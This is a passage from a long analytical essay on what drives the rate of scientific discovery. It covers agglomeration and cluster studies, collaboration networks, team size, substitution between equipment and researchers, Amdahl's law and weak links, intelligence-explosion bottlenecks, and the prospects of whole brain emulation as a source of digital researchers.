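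If movement within countries causes most of the effect, the effect should disappear when we compare whole countries. *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation* finds that it does, with patents in 22 countries rising roughly in proportion to population. The fit is poor, though, because countries of the same size differ widely in wealth and industry.

The exponent also varies a lot from place to place, so it would be unwise to treat 1.29 as universal. *Urban geography and scaling of contemporary Indian cities* puts it at about 1.53. In England and Wales it is above 1 if every town of more than 10,000 people counts as a city, but *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* cannot rule out simple proportionality when the minimum is 50,000. *Tomography of scaling* (2019) gives reason to doubt that any single exponent describes the data for cities across the OECD.

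### Links between authors in growing fields

Co-authorship in scientific fields shows a similar pattern. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) tracks it in nine fields over several decades. In all nine, the number of links between authors grew faster than the number of authors, with exponents from 1.05 to 1.38. The table shows what some of these exponents imply when a field doubles in size.

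| Field | Exponent | Change in links per author | Change in network density |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | +4% | −48% |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | +16% | −42% |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | +21% | −40% |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | +28% | −36% |
| Cosmic inflation | 1.38 | +30% | −35% |

Network density here means the share of possible links between authors that exist. It falls as a field grows, even though each author has more collaborators, because doubling the number of authors roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs.

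As links accumulate, small groups merge until a chain of co-authors connects nearly everyone in the field. Bettencourt and Kaiser see this as a sign that a real field has formed, with shared questions and methods. In their earlier work, cold fusion was the only field where the number of links grew only as fast as the number of authors. But cold fusion failed because other laboratories could not reproduce its central result, and more co-authorship would not have saved it. A method that works attracts collaborators, so discoveries can cause connections as well as result from them.

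Co-authorship can also be a poor measure of contact. A paper with 1,000 authors links 499,500 pairs of people, most of whom may never have spoken to each other. *Structure dynamics of evolving scientific networks* (2020) finds that the physics network became denser because of very large collaborations, and that networks in disciplines without them did not become denser.

### Inventors who move to larger clusters

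Talented inventors may gather in larger clusters, but tracking the same inventors as they move removes much of this bias. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used records of 109,846 prolific American inventors. He defined a cluster as the inventors working in one research field in one city, and estimated how an inventor's yearly patents change with the size of the cluster. The elasticity is about 0.066, so an inventor whose cluster doubles in size gets 4.7 per cent more patents, and one whose cluster grows tenfold gets 16 per cent more.

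Even this small effect would matter nationally, because inventors are so concentrated. Moretti calculates that spreading each field's inventors evenly across American cities would reduce the number of US patents by about 11 per cent.

He also studied Rochester, New York, where the camera-film company Kodak once employed more than half of all inventors. When digital photography destroyed the market for film, the city's cluster shrank by 49 per cent. Between 1996 and 2007, inventors in Rochester who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography became about 21 per cent less productive relative to inventors elsewhere. This drop is suspiciously large, because at an elasticity of 0.066, losing half the cluster should have reduced their productivity by only 4 or 5 per cent. Rochester presumably also lost investors, suppliers and optimism, and a single city is a small sample.

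A comment by Michael Wiebe (2026), published under the same title, has since cast doubt on the estimates for movers. Wiebe reports two serious errors. Moretti's test for whether promising inventors choose larger clusters did not use the change in cluster size caused by moving. With a corrected test, Wiebe found no effect. Moretti also used the expansion of firms in other cities to isolate growth that had no local cause. A coding error had put the data in the wrong order, and once Wiebe fixed it, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

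In his appendix, Wiebe still finds the correlation in a cleaned-up sample, with an elasticity of 0.059. But he finds that citations per patent fall as clusters grow, perhaps because companies in large clusters obtain more patents for use in lawsuits. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, his account of the work, he adds that the correlation is much stronger in large clusters than in small ones.

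The remaining evidence is a small correlation whose cause is uncertain, but clusters may still have an effect. Wiebe acknowledges that errors in the records of inventors' moves could explain his result, because frequent errors would shrink the estimate towards zero even if the real effect were positive.

### Science divided by war

The First World War cut scientists off from one another for reasons that had nothing to do with their research. Journals arrived late or not at all, conferences stopped, and after the war the Allies boycotted German and Austrian scientists. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to the enemy camp's pre-war work did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the new research rather than refusing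 to cite it.

Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing fields that had depended on the enemy's best research with fields that had depended on research at home. American biochemists had relied on work from Germany and its allies, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on enemy research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

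The war disrupted research in many other ways, but the result holds when Iaria and colleagues compare scientists within the same camp or leave out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. Output did not fall significantly among scientists who had relied on research from other countries in their own camp, where contact was easier.

Access to the very best papers seems to have mattered most. The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half. Adding random links to a network may therefore raise output much less than giving good scientists access to the few results they need.

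### Email, dead stars and dismissed colleagues

American universities joined BITNET, an early email network, at different times in the 1980s. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) used papers in seven engineering journals to show that joining increased collaboration between universities. Middle-ranking universities benefited most, mainly by working more with top ones. The effect was largest for universities near each other, which suggests that email helped people stay in touch with colleagues they could also meet in person.

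Patents, a more direct measure of discovery than collaboration, also rose. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mostly through new teams. Corporate inventors with no university connection did not, which suggests that the increase didn't happen just because BITNET reached universities in regions that were about to boom.

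In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied how the unexpected mid-career deaths of 112 eminent scientists affected their collaborators. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. According to MIT News, it fell more sharply for those whose topics were closer to the dead scientist's. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a star benefits people working on the same ideas much more than people who are only nearby or socially close.

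Fabian Waldinger (2012) reached a compatible result in *Peer Effects in Science*, which studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany after the Nazi dismissals of 1933. Some departments lost many excellent scientists and others lost none, yet Waldinger found no evidence that losing good colleagues made the remaining scientists less productive. Iaria and colleagues cite two later studies that also found no benefit from having a star in the department. The scientists who stayed might have gained equipment or students from those who left, which could hide a loss. Still, a good colleague in the same department apparently does little for a scientist's productivity unless they work on related problems.

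A star scientist can also hold a field back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found that after an eminent life scientist died, former collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

### When everyone copies the same answer

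David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) used a simulation to show how good communication could do this in general. They gave each of 100 simulated problem-solvers a solution of 20 yes-or-no choices. In each round, a solver copied its neighbours' best solution if it was better than its own. Otherwise it tried changing one choice and kept the change if the score improved.

On simple problems, where each choice helped or hurt regardless of the others, every network found the best solution, and dense networks found it faster. On complex problems, the value of each choice depended on several others, so a solver could reach a solution that no single change would improve, even though a much better one existed. In dense networks, everyone soon copied the best early solution and got stuck on it. Sparse networks improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions, because different groups had time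 to explore different possibilities.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found the same trade-off in models of scientists who learn from uncertain evidence. Suppose an old treatment cures half of patients and a new one cures slightly more, but nobody knows this yet. Each scientist tests the treatment that seems better and sees the results of those she is connected to. If the new treatment does badly in its first trials by chance and everybody sees the results, they all stop testing it, so no new evidence is gathered that could correct the mistake. In a sparse network, some scientists don't see the bad results and keep testing the new treatment.

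Zollman's main example is research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors already suspected that bacteria caused ulcers when a large study in 1954 failed to find any in patients' stomachs. Most researchers abandoned the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s. If researchers had been less connected, they might have kept looking.

Splitting a research community into isolated groups can reduce the risk that every researcher settles on the wrong answer. Suppose one fully connected community has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. If it splits into five isolated groups, each has less evidence, so its risk might rise to, say, 50 per cent, but the chance that all five are wrong is only about 3 per cent. This helps only if the groups' mistakes are independent and the groups can later compare their answers and recognise the right one.

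Later work has narrowed Zollman's result. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) showed that sparse networks beat dense ones only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small trials and little difference between the options. With plenty of evidence, dense networks are just as reliable, and faster.

### Experiments with people

Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) tested the idea on groups of people who combined ingredients in a computer game to develop a remedy. Each group could improve its remedy along different paths, and the best remedies required products from more than one path. In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was doing best and soon all followed the same path. Partly connected groups explored more widely and produced complex remedies that no fully connected group found.

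The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but Derex and Boyd designed the game so that the best solutions needed two separate lines of work. We therefore can't infer from their results how common such problems are in science.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) got the opposite result. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a map for the best place to drill for oil, and each player could see where three others had drilled and what they had earned. Mason and Watts gave the map the misleading local peaks that supposedly favour slow communication, yet groups in which news spread quickly did better than those in which it spread slowly. Mason and Watts attribute this to how players chose between copying and exploring. Lazer and Friedman's solvers copied a better solution whenever they saw one, but real people do not follow such a fixed rule.

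Every player in Mason and Watts's networks had three neighbours, so the networks differed only in how quickly news could travel. Their result contradicts the claim that slow communication is better, but does not show that 15 neighbours would have been better than three. Players could also try a new place in seconds, whereas a scientist who abandons an approach may lose years of training and equipment. A field that has settled on the wrong method therefore has more trouble leaving it than the players had in moving.

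Dense contact therefore suits problems where people can easily recognise a better answer and improve it step by step, as when engineers refine a working manufacturing process. It also suits urgent problems, because sparse networks take longer. Looser contact suits problems where early results mislead or where the solution combines approaches that need time to develop separately. The fields that Chu and Evans found stuck on the same famous papers may have had too much of the same information rather than too little contact. More contact in such fields could lower λ.

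Groups can sometimes get both advantages by alternating between working separately and sharing answers. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer (2018) had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of points. Groups whose members always saw one another's answers had good solutions on average but seldom found the shortest route. People working alone found it more often but did worse on average. Groups that shared answers only occasionally had average solutions about as good as those of the constant sharers, and found the shortest route about as often as people working alone.

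### Larger teams

Teams now do most research. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams received 1.7 times as many citations as papers by single authors at the start of the period and 2.1 times as many at the end.

That advantage is per paper. A team of three whose paper gets 2.1 times as many citations as a solo paper earns only 0.7 times as many per author. This comparison understates what teams contribute if their members also work on several other papers, and overstates it if teams get more citations because they have more friends and students. Good researchers may also find it easier to recruit collaborators, so some of the advantage may come from their ability.

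Patents show a similar decline per person. Bettencourt and colleagues report that the average American patent had 1.64 inventors in 1980 and 2.52 in 2000, while patents per inventor fell from 1.03 to 0.79. If teams grew because of the burden of knowledge, smaller teams would have done even worse, and teamwork did not cause the fall in output per person.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) compared small and large teams using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew on older, less popular ones and were more likely to produce disruptive work, as measured by the CD index. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between small and large teams, so different kinds of scientists choosing different teams can't fully explain it.

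Holst and his colleagues found flaws in that index, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Some projects, such as building the Large Hadron Collider, also need large teams. And because the index favors work that breaks with the past, a large team that confirms an important theory scores badly.

### Working at a distance

Location still matters despite cheap communication. Moretti notes that the ten largest clusters held 70 per cent of American inventors in computer science in 2007, and that such shares were higher than in 1971, before email.

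Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023) compared remote and local teams in 20 million papers and 4 million patents from 1960 to 2020. Remote teams were less likely to produce disruptive work, again measured by the CD index. Their members more often shared technical tasks, such as running experiments and analysing data, and less often conceived the research together. But teams choose whether to work remotely. A team with a clear plan can easily divide the work between cities, and a clear plan may be less likely to lead to a surprising result.

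Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav (2022) avoided that problem by randomly assigning pairs of people to meet in person or by video. The pairs on video thought of fewer creative ideas for using a product but were no worse at choosing the best idea from their list. Brucks and Levav think the video pairs had fewer ideas because looking at a screen narrows people's attention. If they are right, distance itself did not reduce creativity, and another means of communication might avoid the loss.

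## Can the gains from the four inputs be multiplied together?

Multiplying the four gains overstates the total, because extra researchers, hours and ability all lead to some duplicated work and need equipment, and because some of the measured gains overlap. The size of the error depends mostly on whether laboratories and instruments can grow along with the research workforce.

Suppose a country doubles its number of researchers, and each one spends twice as many hours on research and gets twice as much done per hour. The table shows how the rate of discovery changes under three assumptions.

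| Assumption | Calculation | Rate of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Every gain counts in full | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 times |
| Researchers duplicate some work (λ = 0.75) | 8^0.75 | 4.8 times |
| Equipment also stays fixed, and labour has a one-third share in research | 8^(1/3) = 2, then 2^0.75 | 1.7 times |

With a λ of 0.4, close to the estimate for computer chess, the last two results fall to 2.3 and 1.3. The calculation leaves out connectedness, which has no natural unit to double.

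The gains can be multiplied together as long as each is discounted first. With λ = 0.75, a single doubling raises the rate of discovery 1.682 times, and 1.682 × 1.682 × 1.682 is again about 4.8. All these figures describe the rate at today's level of technology. Because further improvements get harder, a permanent eightfold increase in effective researchers would eventually raise the level of technology only about 1.9 times (with β = 2.4).

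A one-third share for labour is low for most fields. Besiroglu and colleagues report that equipment takes 3 to 20 per cent of research spending in American academic science and engineering. For two tasks in computer vision, which needs a lot of computing power, they put the share at 29 to 44 per cent. If equipment has a 15 per cent share and labour the rest, the last result in the table rises from 1.7 to 3.8. If equipment's share is 44 per cent, the result is 2.4. But researchers may also run short of buildings, materials and patients for clinical trials.

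### When equipment stays fixed

The last row of the table assumes that labour's share stays the same however much labour there is. A thousand times as many chemists would then supply ten times the research effort in the same laboratory, although most of them would be queuing for the instruments. Economists often use a more flexible equation with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

research effort = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

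K is equipment and L is effective labour. Both are set to 1 at the start, and the coefficients of ½ give them equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any lack of equipment. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. At exactly 1, the equation becomes K^½ × L^½, which has fixed exponents like the calculation in the first table.

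With σ = 0.5, the equation simplifies to 1 / (½/K + ½/L). Eight times the labour with the same equipment gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or 1.78 times the effort. As labour grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and effort approaches 1 / 0.5, so adding labour alone can at most double research effort.

| σ | 8 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
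| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 3.7 | 266 | no limit |

These are multiples of research effort, so λ still has to be applied to get the rate of discovery.

The limits disappear if equipment grows as fast as labour, because eight times as much of both gives eight times the effort whatever σ is. The table therefore matters most while an owner can add researchers faster than anyone can build laboratories.

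### Evidence on substitution in research

Economists have few estimates of σ for research itself. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) used US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and estimated that σ between research capital and research labour is 0.7 to 0.8. They found that capital was the scarcer input and held research back. They think researchers need ever better equipment to find ideas, which is different from ideas getting harder to find.

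A σ in that range still allows large gains. If labour and equipment have equal weights, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by 5 when σ is 0.7 and by 16 when it is 0.8. If equipment has a weight of only 20 per cent, these limits rise to 43 and 625.

However, their measure of capital is imprecise. They added up past research investment from the national accounts, which counts researchers' pay as well as equipment. They also assumed that research capital loses 15 per cent of its value each year, though some estimates exceed 30 per cent. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, also favours a σ below 1. It attributes at least 77 per cent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour.

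In computer vision, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated σ to be very close to 1. But they used an approximation accurate only near 1, and their data cover just two tasks.

The estimates for AI companies vary most. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how four companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as computing got cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured computing power directly, and at −0.10 when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. A negative σ is impossible in their model. They had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of what it used to train models, and they urge caution about the results.

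In research that depends on physical experiments, σ is probably below 1, but the evidence is too weak to show how far below. The result for a very large research workforce depends almost entirely on how far below 1 it is.

### Amdahl's law

A similar limit applies when machines speed up some research tasks and not others. Computer engineers know it as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *p* of the work runs *k* times as fast and the rest runs at the old speed, then

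overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Muehlhauser and Salamon make the point in a footnote, using the extreme case in which automated tasks take no time. Going from 50 to 51 per cent automated then raises overall speed by only 2 per cent, but going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it, because it halves the remaining work.

| Share of work automated | Speed if automated work is instantaneous | Speed if automated work is 10 times as fast |
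|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 times | 1.82 times |
| 51% | 2.04 times | 1.85 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 98% | 50 times | 8.5 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | no limit | 10 times |

Automating the last few per cent of the work matters so much only when the automated work is extremely fast. If it runs at ten times normal speed, raising the automated share from 98 to 99 per cent increases overall speed by only 8 per cent.

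The percentages refer to time, not to the number of tasks. A program that does nine of a biologist's ten tasks has automated only half her work if the tenth, growing the cells, takes half her time. The early stages of automation may therefore be a poor guide to the later ones. Progress may be slow at 50 per cent and still become very fast at 99, and the second half of the work may be harder to automate than the first.

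AI helps much more with some parts of research than others. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into stages and contrast strong aids to design, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, with weaker tools for finding good questions. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law includes the first two but treats the strength of the bottlenecks as fixed.

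### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, let that strength vary. They model an economy as a set of tasks with a σ below 1, so that every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit the total. They call the scarce tasks weak links. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become infinitely productive while the others stay as they are, output rises to

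(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

times its old level. With σ = 0.5 this is 1 / (1 − s), the same as Amdahl's law for instantaneous work. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy, so producing it in unlimited amounts would raise total output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the part that consists of paid mental work, would raise output by less than 20 per cent. Even if 95 per cent of the economy became infinitely productive, output would rise only 3.6 times.

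As evidence for a low σ, they point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. They also cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for σ between capital and labour, and argue that σ between tasks must be even lower.

Automation can still transform the economy if it keeps spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if it had stopped spreading in 1950, the United States would have lost 87 per cent of its later growth in total factor productivity, even if existing machines had kept improving as fast as they did. In their forecasts, automation also speeds up the production of ideas, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole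 economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

The paper is preliminary, and some of its inputs are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks was automated in each period, and called this a "heroic measurement". In their model, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation reduces that figure to 0.1 percentage points. They also assume that ideas are produced from the same mix of goods and services as everything else, so research in their model has the same weak links as restaurants and nursing homes.

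Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI companies' very high ones to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, disputes how long weak links will last. He expects annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

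The weak links in research depend on what the machines can do. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A digital mind that matched a capable researcher could make those decisions too. The remaining weak links would be physical, such as growing crops, building instruments and waiting for patients to recover.

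### Counting gains twice

When a field grows, each author usually gains collaborators, so a λ estimated from headcounts already includes whatever the extra collaboration contributes. Multiplying the result by a separate gain for closer contact would count that contribution twice. A separate gain makes sense only if contact improves more than it would from growth alone, as when email connected universities that had rarely worked together.

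Ability overlaps with time and training. Test scores partly reflect schooling, and people who score well may also work longer hours. Suppose a group of able researchers publishes three times as much as its colleagues but also works 20 per cent longer. Its members then publish 2.5 times as much per hour. Multiplying the factor of 3 by 1.2 for longer hours gives 3.6, which counts the extra hours twice.

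Measures of research effort can contain a similar overlap. Bloom and colleagues count a researcher who earns twice the standard wage as two researchers. If pay reflects ability, a further multiplier for ability would count it twice.

Analysts can also count discounts twice. If companies hire more researchers without buying more equipment, a λ estimated from their patents already reflects the shortage of equipment. Discounting again for fixed equipment, as in the last row of the first table, then makes the total too low.

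The product can also be too low because some inputs make others more valuable. Able researchers seem to gain more from contact, since the most productive scientists lost the most output when the First World War cut off foreign research. Equipment also makes people more productive. Helmers and Overman, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that scientists near a new British synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, published more relative to scientists elsewhere in the country.

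If better contact raised λ from 0.75 to 0.85, eight times as much labour would yield 5.9 times the discoveries instead of 4.8. With a thousand times as much labour, the multiple would double, from 178 to 355. An improvement in communication that hardly matters among a few researchers could therefore matter a great deal among millions of digital ones. But nobody has measured how far communication can raise λ, and very close contact might lower it.

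### Beyond the observed range

Small errors in the exponents also matter much more when the multiples are large. For an eightfold increase in labour, a λ of 0.75 gives about twice the result of a λ of 0.4. For a thousandfold increase, it gives 11 times the result, and for a millionfold increase, 126 times.

The estimates of σ have the same problem. In the data that Growiec and colleagues used, research capital grew by 3.4 per cent a year and research labour by 2.1 per cent, so capital per researcher roughly doubled in half a century. Adding digital researchers to existing laboratories would instead lower capital per researcher, perhaps by a factor of a thousand.

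With equal weights and fixed equipment, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.39 if it is 0.75 and 1.41 if it is 1. It is hard to distinguish between these values with a few decades of noisy data. But multiplying labour by a thousand multiplies effort by 2, 6 and 32 respectively.

The speed of an increase in research effort matters as well as its size. American research effort rose 23-fold over about seventy years, which gave companies time to build laboratories and journals time to multiply. Laboratories and journals would not keep up with an equally large increase within a year, so the historical λ may be too high for a sudden increase.

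### Can researchers work around the bottlenecks?

The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel think that bottlenecks will not hold digital researchers back for long. In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked a mailing list what would most limit how fast machine intelligence could grow. He suggested the rate of economic growth, investment, experiments, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth and the speed of light. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) responds to each item, and assumes a human-level AI whose successors do research 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people.

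Some of their replies are strong. Countries and companies would almost certainly invest heavily in a working human-level AI. Limited bandwidth between AIs should not matter much at first, because they could split research into many separate problems. Electronic signals travel so much faster than nerve impulses that the speed-of-light limit leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Other replies depend on one another. If software proves too complex to improve, Loosemore and Goertzel propose building faster hardware. If hardware is scarce, they expect the AIs to help design and produce better hardware. But they acknowledge that an AI would need a hardware laboratory for this and that some of its experiments might be slow, so much of their case depends on the speed of experiments.

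They argue that since research today is short of able scientists, it would be an odd coincidence if it had also reached the limit of how fast experiments can go. They point out that companies complain about the cost of research staff, not about how slowly natural processes run. If there were more scientists, some would invent faster ways to run experiments. An AI, for example, might replace the slow growth of a silicon crystal with a few clever experiments on a tiny scale.

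But research can easily be short of both scientists and equipment. A sensible laboratory manager divides the budget so that an extra dollar would bring the same benefit whichever it was spent on, which means more of either would help. Companies also have little reason to complain about limits set by nature, since complaining cannot change them. Growiec and colleagues' finding that capital was the scarcer input also counts against the argument, although their measure of capital is poor.

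Loosemore and Goertzel are probably right that experiments could go faster than they do now, but their conclusion requires experiments to speed up enormously. Suppose experiments take 10 per cent of the time in a typical project and thinking becomes instantaneous. If experiments stay at their present speed, the project goes ten times as fast. For the project to go 1,000 times as fast, experiments must go 100 times as fast, including any that involve growing plants or watching patients age.

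Loosemore and Goertzel conclude that a thousand years of science might arrive in one year, provided that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor. That condition assumes an answer to the question Sandberg had raised. Their reply is more convincing over decades, when people and AIs could build new instruments and factories, than over the first months or years.

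## What would whole brain emulation do to each input?

Whole brain emulation could raise all four inputs, but early emulations would need so much hardware that they would hardly speed up science. On one estimate, all the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 emulations. The gains would be large only if each emulation needed roughly a thousandth of the hardware that this estimate assumes. Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of even a worm.

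### What an emulation requires

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating a human brain in 2008. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) reviews progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation and an emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal processes, down to some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for research because an emulated scientist would need to make discoveries that aren't in her old notebooks.

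The first step is to scan the brain, which destroys it. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under a microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

The second step is to work out what each neuron does. A connectome shows that two neurons touch, but electron microscope images reveal little about the molecules that set the strength of the connection or how easily a neuron fires. In very small animals, researchers can get some of this information by recording neurons in the living brain. In a mouse, microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres, so researchers would have to infer the behaviour of most neurons from their structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call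 an unsolved problem. Even good recordings may not be enough to determine what each neuron does, because different settings of a model can produce the same activity.

The third step is to run the model on a computer, connected to a virtual body and surroundings.

The rules of learning may be the hardest part of a brain to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a forum post written with an AI system's help, points out that most brain models keep the connections between neurons fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. It would be useless as a researcher because it would forget each result before it could build on it. To learn the rules, scientists would need to watch the same connections change over hours or days, but the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue they image.

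### Wiring maps and working models

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Working models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete for about ten individuals | Crawls in a virtual body but cannot learn |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | Some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | Some responses in feeding and grooming |
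| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | All neurons simulated, with guessed wiring |

A complete wiring map does not give a working emulation. Biologists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and 40 years later no model reproduces everything the worm does. One reason is that a crawling worm swings its head too fast for microscopes to follow, so the best recordings capture only about half its neurons and require the worm to be held still.

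The fruit fly is the most impressive case so far. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a model from the University of California, Berkeley, that uses the fly's real wiring. When researchers fed sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But most of the virtual brain was inactive, and the model did not fly, learn or court a mate.

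Scientists have mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, but have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The largest simulation of a human brain, at Fudan University in China, covered 86 billion neurons and ran at 1/120 of normal speed on 14,000 graphics processors. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections.

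Brain maps are getting much cheaper. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals, and new software from Google cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Schons estimates that the cost would have to fall further, to one cent per neuron, for a human map to cost a billion dollars in total. Methods for recording what neurons do are improving too, but nobody expects to record a whole mammalian brain soon. Scientists may therefore have a complete mouse map well before they know how to run it as an emulation.

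Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could exist in three to eight years, a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also estimates a few decades, but it draws on the same 2025 report, so it is not independent support.

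He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any particular person, which matters a lot for the argument about ability.

### Number: copies limited by hardware

A new human researcher takes two or three decades to raise and train. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) contrasts this with a digital mind, which its owner could copy quickly, paying only for the hardware to run the copy. Hanson argued in 1994 and 2008 that owners would keep making copies until the wage of one more copy fell to the cost of running it. Steven Kaas and colleagues studied the economics of copyable software minds more generally in 2010.

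The number of copies would therefore depend on how much hardware each one needs. Sotala reports that Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely requirement was between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second, and that a million dollars would buy that much computing power sometime between 2019 and 2044. The earliest dates in that range have already proved wrong. Even 10^18 operations per second would take about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $30,000 an hour to rent.

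Copies would also go first to profitable work. Basic research often earns little for whoever funds it, so the number of emulated scientists could grow more slowly than the number of emulated accountants.

Copies of one chemist think alike and may well pick the same problems, but a manager can easily prevent this by giving each copy a different problem. Copies might duplicate less work than people, because people resist being told what to study.

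A manager can't make copies of a chemist think of ideas that the original would never have had. If she always overlooks a certain kind of explanation, a million copies of her will too. Copies become less alike as they have different experiences, which should help. Emulating many different people would help more, but each would need a separate scan, costing billions of dollars at today's prices.

### Ability: copying the best people

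Expanding the human research workforce tends to lower its average ability. With emulation, an owner could raise the average by copying only the most productive people. If a top scientist is ten times as productive as an average one, 1,000 copies of her would produce as much as 10,000 average scientists, before accounting for duplicated work.

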